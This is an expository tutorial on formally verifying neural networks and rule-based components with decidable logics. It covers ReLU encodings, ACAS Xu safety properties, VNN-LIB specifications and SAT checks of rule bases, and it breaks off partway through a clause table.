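# Formal verification of neural and rule-based AI components with decidable logics

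## What is being verified, and what it means for a logic to be decidable

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case the statement covers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. A year earlier, Turing had described "unorganized machines", a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. Research on verification and research on neural networks then had almost no contact until recently, when people began using neural networks for tasks such as steering cars and advising aircraft, where a wrong output can hurt someone.

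The component being verified is a trained neural network, a set of rules or a decision-tree model, with its parameters fixed. The verifier translates the component and the property into a formula of some logic, and a program called a solver works out whether the formula can be true. A logic is decidable if some program can determine this for every formula in the logic in finite time.

### Two small components

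After training, a neural network is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. Albarghouthi's smallest example takes one number $x$, computes $2x+1$, and applies the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore computes $\max(0, 2x+1)$.

A slightly larger one comes from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*. It has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

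$$y = 0.24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2) + 0.84\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2) + 0.97\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2) + 0.07$$

Nobody can see from the weights what this function does. In Bollig's three examples, the inputs (3, 2) yield 3.049, (4, 9) yield 9.026, and (4, 93) yield 92.79. It seems to return the larger of the two numbers, with a small error.

A rule base is a fixed set of if-then statements. Take two rules for a train:

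1. If there is an obstacle on the track, brake.
2. If the signal is green and the train is late, accelerate.

The train brakes or accelerates only when a rule triggers it. The rules also define a fixed function, which maps facts that are true or false to commands that are on or off.

### Testing some inputs and proving a property for all

Engineers have traditionally validated networks by running them on a large collection of inputs and checking the outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so nobody can test every input. For example, Bollig's small network misses the true maximum by at most 0.21 on the three inputs above, but on (100, 0) it returns 107.9 instead of 100.

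A tester might find that point by chance when the network has only two inputs, but this is unlikely when the inputs are the thousands of pixels in an image. A deliberate search for bad inputs can fail to find one even if one exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021) note in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that neither testing nor adversarial attacks can guarantee the absence of errors.

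Testing the rule base can amount to proof if it covers every combination of facts. Three true-or-false facts have only eight combinations, which a person can check by hand. Sixty facts have about $10^{18}$, which would take some 36,000 years to test at a million per second.

Verification proves a property that can be stated mathematically, which is narrower than the task a network is trained to do. Albarghouthi notes that no one can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why we train a network to do it. In the general form given by Liu and colleagues, a property states that if the input lies in a set $\mathcal{X}$, then the output lies in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. For Bollig's network, one such property is "if both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the output never exceeds the larger input by more than 1". A proof of this property covers infinitely many inputs, but none outside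 that range, such as (11, 0).

### Refutation

To prove that a property holds for every input in a region, one usually negates the property and has a solver check whether any input satisfies the negation. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists and the property holds throughout the region. If it returns "satisfiable", it also provides a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) defines the verification problem in this form, as finding input and output values that fit both the network and a set of constraints, or concluding that there are none. Newcomers often misread "satisfiable" as good news, but here it means that the property has failed.

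The property of Bollig's network is small enough to check by hand. A counterexample would be an input with $y > x_1 + 1$ and $y > x_2 + 1$. The first neuron's input is never negative in the region, so the neuron outputs it unchanged. The other two neurons may be on or off, which leaves four cases, each with a linear expression for the output.

| Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output $y$ | What an exception would need |
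|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $0.9943x_1 - 0.0019x_2 + 0.07$ | a negative input |
| on | off | $-0.0048x_1 + 0.9972x_2 + 0.07$ | a negative input |
| off | on | $1.0783x_1 - 0.9511x_2 + 0.07$ | $x_1$ above 11.87 |
| off | off | 0.07 (possible only at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$) | $0.07 > 1$ |

None of these is possible when both inputs lie between 0 and 10, so the negation is unsatisfiable and the property holds. If the inputs can go up to 100, the third row becomes satisfiable, and (100, 0) is one of many counterexamples.

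The same method works on the train. The property is that the rules never command braking and acceleration together. Its negation is satisfiable because both rules apply when there is an obstacle, the signal is green and the train is late. If the designer adds "and there is no obstacle" to the second rule, both rules could apply only if an obstacle were both present and absent. The negation is then unsatisfiable, so the repaired rules have the property.

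### Decidable, sound and complete

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm stops with the correct answer on every question in the class. The term applies to classes of questions, so it makes no sense to call one particular network undecidable, because for any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. The definition sets no limit on how long the algorithm may run before it stops.

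Full logics are often undecidable or take a lot of computation to decide, so people work with a fragment, a restricted part of the logic. A fragment might exclude multiplication of two variables, for example, or the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists".

Liu and colleagues let a verifier return one of three answers ("holds", "violated" or "unknown"). A verifier is sound if the property really holds whenever it answers "holds". Soundness is indispensable but weak by itself, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it never answers "unknown" and its answer "violated" is always right. A sound and complete verifier that always stops is exactly the algorithm that the definition of decidability requires.

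Many practical tools give up completeness for speed. They replace the component with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows all of its real behaviours and possibly others. For Bollig's network, a crude relaxation takes the largest value each neuron can reach on inputs between 0 and 10 and adds these values as if all three neurons could peak at the same input. This gives an upper bound of 20.8 on the output, while the true maximum is 10.85. A tool that used only this bound could prove that the output stays below 21. For a limit of 11, it should return "unknown", although the property holds. Liu and colleagues warn that such a verifier may even report "violated" in this case, so a "violated" result without a concrete counterexample should not be trusted.

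### Three decidable logics

Most work on rule bases and networks uses three logics. Propositional logic has only true-or-false variables. Linear real arithmetic has real-valued variables that can be added, multiplied by constants and compared. Linear integer arithmetic, also called Presburger arithmetic, allows the same operations on whole numbers. Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic* describes it as the first choice in formal verification for reasoning about systems with infinitely many states. The table lists linear real arithmetic twice, once for its quantifier-free fragment and once for the full logic.

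| Logic | Example formula | Worst-case cost of deciding it |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | $(p \vee q) \wedge (\neg p \vee r)$ | NP-complete |
| Linear real arithmetic, quantifier-free | $0 \le x \wedge x \le 1 \wedge (y = 0 \vee y = 2x+1) \wedge y > 3$ | NP-complete |
| Linear real arithmetic, full | $\forall x \forall y\,(x < y \Rightarrow \exists z\,(x < z \wedge z < y))$ | Doubly exponential time is enough |
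| Linear integer arithmetic, full | $\forall x \exists y \exists z\,(x = 2y \vee x = 2z+1)$ | At least doubly exponential time; triply exponential is enough |

The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$, $\neg$ and $\Rightarrow$ mean "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and $\forall$ and $\exists$ mean "for all" and "there exists". The first formula is satisfiable. The second is not, since $2x+1$ cannot exceed 3 when $x$ is at most 1. The third, from Bollig, means that there is another number between any two numbers, which is true of the reals but not of the integers. The last, which *Three views on Presburger arithmetic* (Chistikov, 2026) uses to introduce the subject, means that every number is even or odd.

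A problem is NP-complete if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem of that kind. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Doubly exponential time grows much faster, and $2^{2^n}$ already has 309 digits at $n = 10$. Quantifiers cause the jump to doubly exponential time in linear integer arithmetic, which is also NP-complete without them.

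Most network properties stay in the second row, which requires less computation, because they can be checked by refutation. The negation of "for all inputs the output is safe" is "there is an input whose output is unsafe", and a satisfiability check already tests whether such an input exists. Bollig shows that robustness, fairness and the equivalence of two networks all take this form. The full logic is needed when the quantifiers alternate, as in "for every output there is an input that produces it".

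The negation also affects how easily a result can be checked. Deciding whether an exception exists is NP-complete, and anyone can check a counterexample. Bollig classifies proving that no exception exists as coNP-complete, the complementary class, and no known form of evidence for it is short in every case.

### Why "or" is expensive

A linear inequality divides space in two and holds on one side. Several inequalities joined by "and" all hold in one convex region with flat sides. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can determine in polynomial time whether that region is empty. A network whose neurons only add and multiply by constants produces only constraints of this kind, so Bollig can place its verification in polynomial time too.

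An "or" breaks the region into pieces, and an exception may hide in any of them. ReLU is an "or". If $z$ is the neuron's input and $h$ its output, the logical form is

$$(z \le 0 \wedge h = 0) \vee (z > 0 \wedge h = z).$$

Fixing each neuron as on or off leaves a linear program. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that $n$ neurons allow $2^n$ such choices, and that a solver that splits cases may have to check all of them. The hand calculation above needed only four of the eight cases because the first neuron never switched off.

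Even a cleverer method probably can't avoid the cases, because a ReLU network can encode propositional logic. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - r_1 - r_2 - r_3)$ equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is true and 0 if none is. Network inputs are real numbers, so the encoding must also rule out values like 0.4. It can do this by requiring $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - r) - 0.5$ to be zero, which happens only at $r = 0$ and $r = 1$. For any propositional formula in a standard form, one can combine such expressions into a network that can reach a certain output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast exact verifier for ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast solver for propositional logic.

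Katz and colleagues published an argument of this kind in 2017 with their solver Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange found that the part meant to exclude intermediate values excluded none of them, and they supplied a construction that works. Katz and colleagues also repaired theirs. In Sälzer and Lange's version, the difficulty comes from the ReLUs alone. The short evidence for an exception is the pattern of which neurons are on and which are off, and if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Limiting the depth does not help, since *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

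### Undecidable, infeasible and solvable in practice

People often say "undecidable" when they mean "it ran out of time", and the two call for different remedies.

If a class of questions is undecidable, no algorithm can answer all of them on any hardware. Whole-number arithmetic becomes undecidable once variables can be multiplied together. Individual questions in the class may still be easy, such as whether 49 is the square of a whole number. For some logics, including one that matters for networks with smooth activation functions, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.

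A decidable question can still be impractical to answer, because an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish may not do so within the life of the project. Checking every combination of active and inactive states for sixty ReLU neurons, at a million linear programs a second, would take 36,000 years, the same as for the sixty facts above. Sälzer and Lange observe that all known exact algorithms scale badly to networks of the size used in real applications.

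Some questions are hard in theory but solvable in practice. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a particular network on a particular region may be much easier. Many neurons may never switch within the region, and a solver can discard many cases at once. Reluplex gained its speed by working on the linear part first and leaving the ReLU conditions until later.

A timeout means only that a particular tool did not answer a particular query within its time limit. It is not evidence that the property fails, and for a ReLU network with a linear property it cannot be a sign of undecidability. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown". Running the same analysis for longer may not change that result, but a tighter relaxation or a complete verifier might give a definite answer.

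### The order of the work

A verification runs through five steps.

1. State the property: the region of inputs, and the condition that every output must meet.
2. Encode the component and the negated property in the same logic. For networks, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the usual pair of file formats: ONNX stores the weights, and VNN-LIB, which builds on the input language of general-purpose solvers, holds the constraints on inputs and outputs.
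3. Decide, by running a solver on the result.
4. Check the answer. A counterexample is easy to check: run the component on it and look. "Unsatisfiable" offers no such test, and trusting it means either trusting the solver or demanding a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning that a small independent program can check.
5. Deal with what is left over: the timeouts and unknowns, and whatever part of the original safety requirement no formula in a decidable logic could express.

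## Stating a safety property that a solver can decide

A requirement usually starts as a sentence, such as "if another aircraft is close and coming from the left, turn hard right". A solver needs an input region $P$ and an output condition $Q$ instead, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) combines in one formula for a network $f$:

$$\forall x\,(P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)))$$

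The proof covers only $P$ and $Q$, even if the original sentence meant something else. Some requirements cannot be formalized this way. For "detect every pedestrian", $P$ would have to pick out the images that contain a pedestrian, and no formula does that.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) is nearby, it advises whether to turn and how sharply. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. They later trained neural networks that could replace the table and took up less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for a prototype of these networks. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, still uses the 45 networks and ten properties as a benchmark (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,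 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The advice depends on seven quantities. One is the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. Another is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The developers trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of these two. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has a total of 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers. The ranges below come from the widest region in the ten properties.

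| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| $\theta$ | Direction of the intruder, counterclockwise from the aircraft's own heading | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ radians |
| $\psi$ | Heading of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own | $-\pi$ to $\pi$ radians |
| $v_{own}$ | Speed of the aircraft | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| $v_{int}$ | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

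The network outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Property 3 in words: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. Katz and colleagues turned the first half into

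$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{own} \ge 980,\quad v_{int} \ge 960.$$

So "directly ahead" means within 3.4 degrees of the nose and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. Let $s_0$ be the score of "clear of conflict" and $s_1$ to $s_4$ the other scores. A counterexample is a point in this region with

$$s_0 \le s_1 \wedge s_0 \le s_2 \wedge s_0 \le s_3 \wedge s_0 \le s_4.$$

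Property 5 requires the network to advise "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. In the region, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, its direction $\theta$ is between 0.2 and 0.4 radians, and its relative heading $\psi$ is at most 0.005 radians above $-\pi$. The aircraft flies at 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder at no more than 400. The property fails if *any* of the other four scores is lower than the score for "strong right", so the negation is an "or" of four inequalities, and the solver has to do four searches instead of one. Property 6, which requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder, takes eight searches, because its negation also has four inequalities and its region is in two pieces, one on each side of the aircraft.

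Property 1 is the easiest to write. If the intruder is distant and much slower ($\rho \ge 55947.691$, $v_{own} \ge 1145$, $v_{int} \le 60$), the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500. A counterexample is any input that meets these conditions and gives $s_0 > 1500$. Proving property 1 does not prove that the system will let the aircraft fly straight on, because the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, and another advisory can score lower even when "clear of conflict" scores 1400.

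### Maxima and distances in linear terms

Bollig defines a specification language that adds one kind of statement to linear real arithmetic, $\mathcal{N}(x) = y$, which means that network $\mathcal{N}$ outputs $y$ on input $x$. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can translate any formula of this language into plain linear real arithmetic in polynomial time, so every property the language can express is decidable.

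The language has no symbol for "maximum", but the other symbols can define it. The formula for $m = \max(y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is

$$(m = y_1 \vee \dots \vee m = y_n) \wedge y_1 \le m \wedge \dots \wedge y_n \le m.$$

A classifier's answer is the position of its largest output, written argmax. Ties are possible, so Bollig treats argmax as a set of positions. Bollig's formula for two output vectors $y$ and $y'$ having the same argmax lists every nonempty set of positions and states that one of these sets is the argmax of both vectors. There are 31 such sets for five outputs and almost nine trillion for the 43 classes of a German traffic-sign dataset. A much shorter equivalent formula states that, for each position $i$, $y_i$ is the maximum of $y$ exactly when $y'_i$ is the maximum of $y'$.

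The Manhattan distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute differences $|x_i - x'_i|$. Absolute value is not linear, so Bollig introduces a new variable $z_i$ for each difference and defines it by cases as the larger value minus the smaller. The formula then requires $z_1 + \dots + z_m \le \varepsilon$. When the formula only needs an upper limit on the distance, as here, one can replace the cases with $z_i \ge x_i - x'_i$ and $z_i \ge x'_i - x_i$, which removes an "or" for each $i$. Bounding the largest single difference by $\delta$ is simpler, since $-\delta \le x_i - x'_i \le \delta$ for every $i$ is already linear. Euclidean distance contains squares, so the logic cannot express it.

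### Five kinds of property

**Local robustness.** Small changes to one particular input $a$, which the network puts in class $c$, do not change the class:

$$\forall x, y\,\Big(\mathcal{N}(x) = y \wedge \bigwedge_i -\delta \le x_i - a_i \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{j \ne c} y_j < y_c\Big)$$

For ACAS Xu the last inequality turns round, because the lowest score wins there.

**Monotonicity.** Raising input $k$ while all others stay the same never lowers the output. With $R$ for the region:

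$$\forall x, x', y, y'\,\Big(\mathcal{N}(x) = y \wedge \mathcal{N}(x') = y' \wedge x, x' \in R \wedge x_k \le x'_k \wedge \bigwedge_{i \ne k} x_i = x'_i \;\Rightarrow\; y \le y'\Big)$$

Ladner and colleagues describe benchmarks for networks that databases use to estimate how many rows a query will return. As they describe it, the benchmarks require a larger input to produce a larger output. The formula needs $\le$ rather than $<$, because a broader query may return the same rows.

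Bollig's small network for approximating the larger of two numbers fails this test. It returns 5.056 on (0, 5) and 5.051 on (1, 5), but a true maximum never falls when an input rises. For inputs between 0 and 10, the drop is never more than 0.048, so the network satisfies the weaker property $y \le y' + 0.05$, which may be enough for some uses.

**If-then range.** If every input lies in a given range, so does the output:

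$$\forall x, y\,\Big(\mathcal{N}(x) = y \wedge \bigwedge_i l_i \le x_i \le u_i \;\Rightarrow\; b_1 \le y \le b_2\Big)$$

**Independence from a protected attribute.** Bollig's example is a network that decides on loans and should ignore gender and ethnicity. Let $K$ be the set of features that it may use:

$$\forall x, x', y, y'\,\Big(\mathcal{N}(x) = y \wedge \mathcal{N}(x') = y' \wedge x, x' \in R \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in K} x_i = x'_i \;\Rightarrow\; \text{argmax}(y) = \text{argmax}(y')\Big)$$

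This is a narrow notion of fairness. Everything in $K$ is equal for the two applicants, so a network that uses the home address as a proxy for ethnicity satisfies the formula.

**Equivalence.** Two networks give the same answer throughout $R$, so that a small one can replace a large one there:

$$\forall x, y, y'\,\big(\mathcal{N}_1(x) = y \wedge \mathcal{N}_2(x) = y' \wedge x \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{argmax}(y) = \text{argmax}(y')\big)$$

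### What each choice costs

Monotonicity and independence compare two runs of one network, so the formula contains two copies of that network. For an ACAS Xu network, this raises the number of ReLUs from 300 to 600 and the worst-case number of on-off patterns from $2^{300}$ to $2^{600}$. With one protected attribute, the two copies share every other input, so the input space gains only one dimension.

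Fixing one of the two inputs removes the second copy of the network from the formula. If $x$ is a recorded data point, anyone can run the network on it and put the resulting number into the formula. Local robustness therefore needs only one copy, as does monotonicity around a point. However, each local proof covers only a small box around its point, so even a thousand proofs leave the inputs between the boxes unverified.

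Katz and colleagues also define a global form of robustness, in which any two inputs within $\delta$ of each other must have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Checking it requires two copies of the network and must cover the whole input domain, and in 2017 they could prove it only for small networks. The definition has to compare scores rather than classes, because any classifier that gives two different answers within a connected region would fail the class version. Such a classifier has a boundary in that region, with inputs on either side that are arbitrarily close together.

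None of the five formulas mixes "for all" with "there is", so their negations all stay in the quantifier-free fragment, which takes less computation to decide. The requirement "for every sensor reading there is a control setting that keeps the output below the limit" does mix them. Some requirements that appear to mix them can be split into quantifier-free queries. For example, "every advisory can occur" has the form "for every advisory there is an input that produces it", but because there are only five advisories, it can be checked with five queries, one for each.

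### Remaining useful life

Collins Aerospace contributed a case from aircraft maintenance to VNN-COMP. Its three convolutional networks read sensor measurements over a window of time and estimate how long a mechanical component will last. They have between 400 and 800 inputs. Ladner and colleagues give three types of property:

- For robustness, between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- For monotonicity, inputs shift by 5% to 20% from a given point.
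- For the if-then properties, the estimate must lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

A script generates the robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen points of a test dataset, so they are all local. When sixteen inputs vary, they make up at most 4% of the total, and the rest keep their recorded values. A faulty sensor that distorts its readings across the whole window could easily affect more inputs. The if-then properties are closer to what a maintenance engineer would ask for, since their regions don't depend on which data points the script picked.

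A property that uses a percentage must also state what it is a percentage of. Five per cent of a reading near zero is almost nothing, while five per cent of the sensor's full range is the same amount everywhere, so the two define different regions.

### ONNX and VNN-LIB

A verifier receives the network as an ONNX file, which stores it as a graph of operations and can also run in the finished product. The VNN-LIB file contains the negated property as a list of assertions that a counterexample must satisfy.

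In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, variables beginning with X stand for inputs and those beginning with Y for outputs. Property 3 of ACAS Xu is easy to write as bounds on five X variables and four comparisons between Y variables. But Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so it had no direct way to write monotonicity or equivalence. It also had no formal syntax, and different tools accepted incompatible variants.

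People worked around these limits by building the condition into the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark with a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, where the output must stay close to a linear function $Ax + b$ of the input. To express this input-dependent limit, the benchmark's designers added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output and a layer that computes the linear expression. Another benchmark uses a network that predicts operating points for a power grid. The physical constraints contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express, so a second component inside the network calculates how badly each constraint is violated, and the VNN-LIB file only limits the result.

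For properties that involve several copies of a model, people merged the copies into one ONNX model. Roy and colleagues object that the verified file is then not the deployed file, and that the solver can't reuse results about one copy for the others.

Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks. After a line with the version number, monotonicity of Bollig's small network in its first input looks like this:

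```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0,0]) (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]) (<= U[0,0] 10.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0,1]) (<= X[0,1] 10.0) (== X[0,1] U[0,1])))
(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

The `equal-to` line marks both declarations as referring to the same model, so the solver can transfer bounds between them. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to values inside the network.

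Every variable now has a number type. A deployed network calculates with rounded floating-point numbers, while many solvers treat it as a function on exact real numbers. Anyone who uses the type `real` explicitly allows the solver to do this and accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the deployed network. Assertions still have no quantifiers, but the syntax allows two variables to be multiplied, so a valid file may go beyond linear arithmetic.

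At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the regular track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 specification, and four in the extended track had only that version. Tools could handle most of the 2.0 specifications and fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not support. Roy and colleagues advise recording the VNN-LIB and ONNX versions with every result, because ONNX keeps changing and still has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

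### How specifications go wrong

Sometimes a counterexample reveals a mistake in the property rather than in the network. Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires that, for a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst of the five advisories. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. This was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A badly written property that holds is harder to notice, because no counterexample prompts anyone to check it.

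The worst case is an empty region. If no input satisfies $P$, then "every input in $P$ is safe" is true of any network, and the solver will usually prove it very quickly. Wrong scaling can easily cause this. Suppose a network expects the distance divided by 60,760, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The threshold in property 1 should then be 0.9208. If an engineer leaves it at 55947.691 and also limits the input to between 0 and 1, no input can meet both constraints. Without the limit, the region isn't empty, but it contains only distances that no aircraft will ever report.

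Two easy checks catch most of these errors. One is to give the solver the region alone, without the network or the output condition, and confirm that it returns "satisfiable". The other is to take a point from the region, convert it back to feet and radians, and run the deployed component on it, including the scaling code. For ACAS Xu, the old lookup table gives the expected output.

Gaps are harder to see, and the published ACAS Xu properties have some. An intruder flying exactly towards the aircraft has a relative heading of $\pi$, which is the same direction as $-\pi$. Property 3 requires $\psi \ge 3.10$, so it covers headings up to 2.4 degrees to one side of $\pi$. Headings just to the other side have values near $-\pi$ and are excluded, although they fit the words "moving towards" equally well. Adding "or $\psi \le -3.10$" would close the gap and give the solver a second region to search.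 Property 4, on an intruder flying away, requires $\psi = 0$ exactly, so it excludes a heading that differs by a hundredth of a degree.

The property 3 region fills about one forty-millionth of the input box's volume. Volume doesn't measure how often a situation arises, but such a small fraction shows how much the formula differs from the sentence it formalizes. There are networks for separation times of 1 and 5 seconds but none in between, and no proof about the networks covers the code that chooses one when the time is 3 seconds.

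A solver can also check for gaps between regions. Let $R$ be the region that the requirement should cover and $P_1, \dots, P_k$ the regions of the properties that were proved. If $R \wedge \neg P_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg P_k$ is satisfiable, the solver returns a situation that none of the proved properties covers. The query contains no network, so it is usually easy to solve. Someone still has to write $R$, preferably someone who did not write the $P_i$.

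The radius in a robustness property can be well defined without being physically meaningful. If ACAS Xu inputs are in feet and radians, setting $\delta = 0.1$ for every input allows an error of about an inch in the distance and almost six degrees in the angles. If each input is scaled so that its range has length 1, the same $\delta$ allows 6,076 feet and 36 degrees. Neither set of errors matches a real sensor. Ladner and colleagues note that the perturbation in the power-grid benchmark does not exactly match physical laws, and the benchmark's designers tuned its size by checking whether a simple attack could find a counterexample. That is reasonable for comparing solvers, but we learn little about a power grid from a proof at that radius.

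A useful radius is based on the measured error of each sensor, and usually differs from one input to the next. Katz and colleagues also expect the acceptable radius to vary between points, since it must be smaller for an aircraft near the border between two advisories than for one far from it. Before running the solver, it helps to write the box in physical units and show it to someone who knows the equipment.

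## Checking rule bases, decision trees and binarised networks with propositional logic

Some components can be checked without arithmetic over real numbers. A rule base works with facts that are true or false, and in a binarised network every weight and every neuron output takes one of two values. Propositional logic describes both exactly, so a SAT solver, which decides whether a propositional formula can be true, can check them. Decision trees almost fit this description because they only compare numbers with fixed thresholds, and each comparison is true or false.

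### Five questions about a rule base

Expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, spread in the 1980s, and their builders soon had rule bases too large to check by reading. Early checking programs compared the rules in pairs or in tables. *Verification of confliction and unreachability in rule-based expert systems with model checking* (2014) lists the errors that typically appear as a rule base grows: conflicting, unreachable, subsumed, redundant and circular rules. A subsumed rule has the same conclusion as another rule but more conditions, so it adds nothing. *Verification, Validation and Integrity of Distributed and Interchanged Rule Based Policies* also covers missing rules, as well as contradictions that arise through a chain of rules, where each rule's conclusion is a condition of the next. Comparing rules in pairs can miss these contradictions, but checking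 a formula that contains every rule takes the whole chain into account.

In the table, $R$ is the formula for the whole rule base, $E$ contains known facts about the world, and $C_i$ is the condition of rule $i$.

| Question | Formula for the solver | Defect if the formula is |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict: can outputs $y$ and $z$ be on together? | $R \wedge E \wedge y \wedge z$ | satisfiable |
| Missing case: can all outputs be off? | $R \wedge E \wedge \neg y_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg y_n$ | satisfiable |
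| Forbidden output: can $y$ be on in situation $S$? | $R \wedge E \wedge S \wedge y$ | satisfiable |
| Unreachable rule: can rule $i$ ever apply? | $R \wedge E \wedge C_i$ | unsatisfiable |
| Redundant rule: does rule $i$ ever apply when no other rule gives the same output? | $R \wedge E \wedge C_i \wedge \neg C_j \wedge \neg C_k \wedge \dots$ | unsatisfiable |

In a check for conflicts, missing cases or forbidden outputs, "unsatisfiable" means that the problem cannot occur, but in a check for unreachable or redundant rules, it means that the rule being tested is useless. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) proves a similar result for normative rules in a richer, first-order logic, namely that a rule is redundant exactly when no situation obeys all the other rules and breaks this one. Railway engineers check signalling logic with queries of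 the same kind.

The formula $R$ has to define when an output is off as well as when it is on. If "brake if there is an obstacle and it is close" is encoded as a plain implication, the solver may find an assignment in which the brake is on and the road is empty, because the implication allows it. To avoid this, the encoding combines all the rules for an output into one formula, which makes the output on *exactly when* at least one of their conditions holds.

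### The braking rules

Take a vehicle with three rules:

1. Brake if there is an obstacle and it is close.
2. Warn if there is an obstacle and it is not close, or if a sensor has a fault.
3. Cruise if there is no obstacle.

Let $o$, $c$ and $f$ stand for the facts "obstacle", "close" and "fault", and $b$, $w$ and $k$ for the commands "brake", "warn" and "cruise". Then $R$ is

$$(b \leftrightarrow o \wedge c) \;\wedge\; (w \leftrightarrow (o \wedge \neg c) \vee f) \;\wedge\; (k \leftrightarrow \neg o).$$

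To check whether the vehicle can brake and warn at once, we add $b \wedge w$. The solver returns "satisfiable", with $o$, $c$ and $f$ all true. This is the only such situation, because braking requires a close obstacle, and when the obstacle is close, only the fault can trigger the warning.

Suppose the designer wants only one command at a time and lets a fault trigger the warning only when the brake does not fire:

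$$w \leftrightarrow (o \wedge \neg c) \vee (f \wedge \neg b)$$

The query $b \wedge w$ is now unsatisfiable, but $w \wedge k$ is still satisfiable when there is a fault and no obstacle. The value of $c$ doesn't matter here, so the solver may return an assignment in which something is "close" although there is no obstacle. Adding $c \Rightarrow o$ to $E$ would exclude that assignment, but this is risky when one of the facts is a sensor fault, since a broken sensor might report this combination.

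The designer has to decide whether cruising with a warning is acceptable. It probably isn't if the faulty sensor is the one that looks for obstacles. If cruising also requires no fault, so that $k \leftrightarrow \neg o \wedge \neg f$, exactly one command is on in each of the eight situations. However, the vehicle no longer reports a sensor fault while it brakes, so requiring one command at a time may have been a mistake.

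### Inside a SAT solver

Modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. To see how it works, we can ask whether the final version of the rules allows any two of the three commands to be on together. Suppose the rule base also contains a rule irrelevant to this question: the headlights ($h$) are on exactly when it is dark ($d$).

The solver needs its input as a list of clauses. A clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, and all the clauses must be true at once.

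| Part of the formula | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Brake | $\neg b \vee o$, $\;\neg b \vee c$, $\;b \vee \neg o \vee \neg c$ |
| Warn | $\neg w \vee o \vee f$, $\;\neg w \vee o \vee \neg b$, $\;\neg w \vee \neg c \vee f$, $\;\neg w \vee \neg c \vee \neg b$, $\;w \vee \neg o \vee c$, $\;w \vee \neg f \vee b$ |
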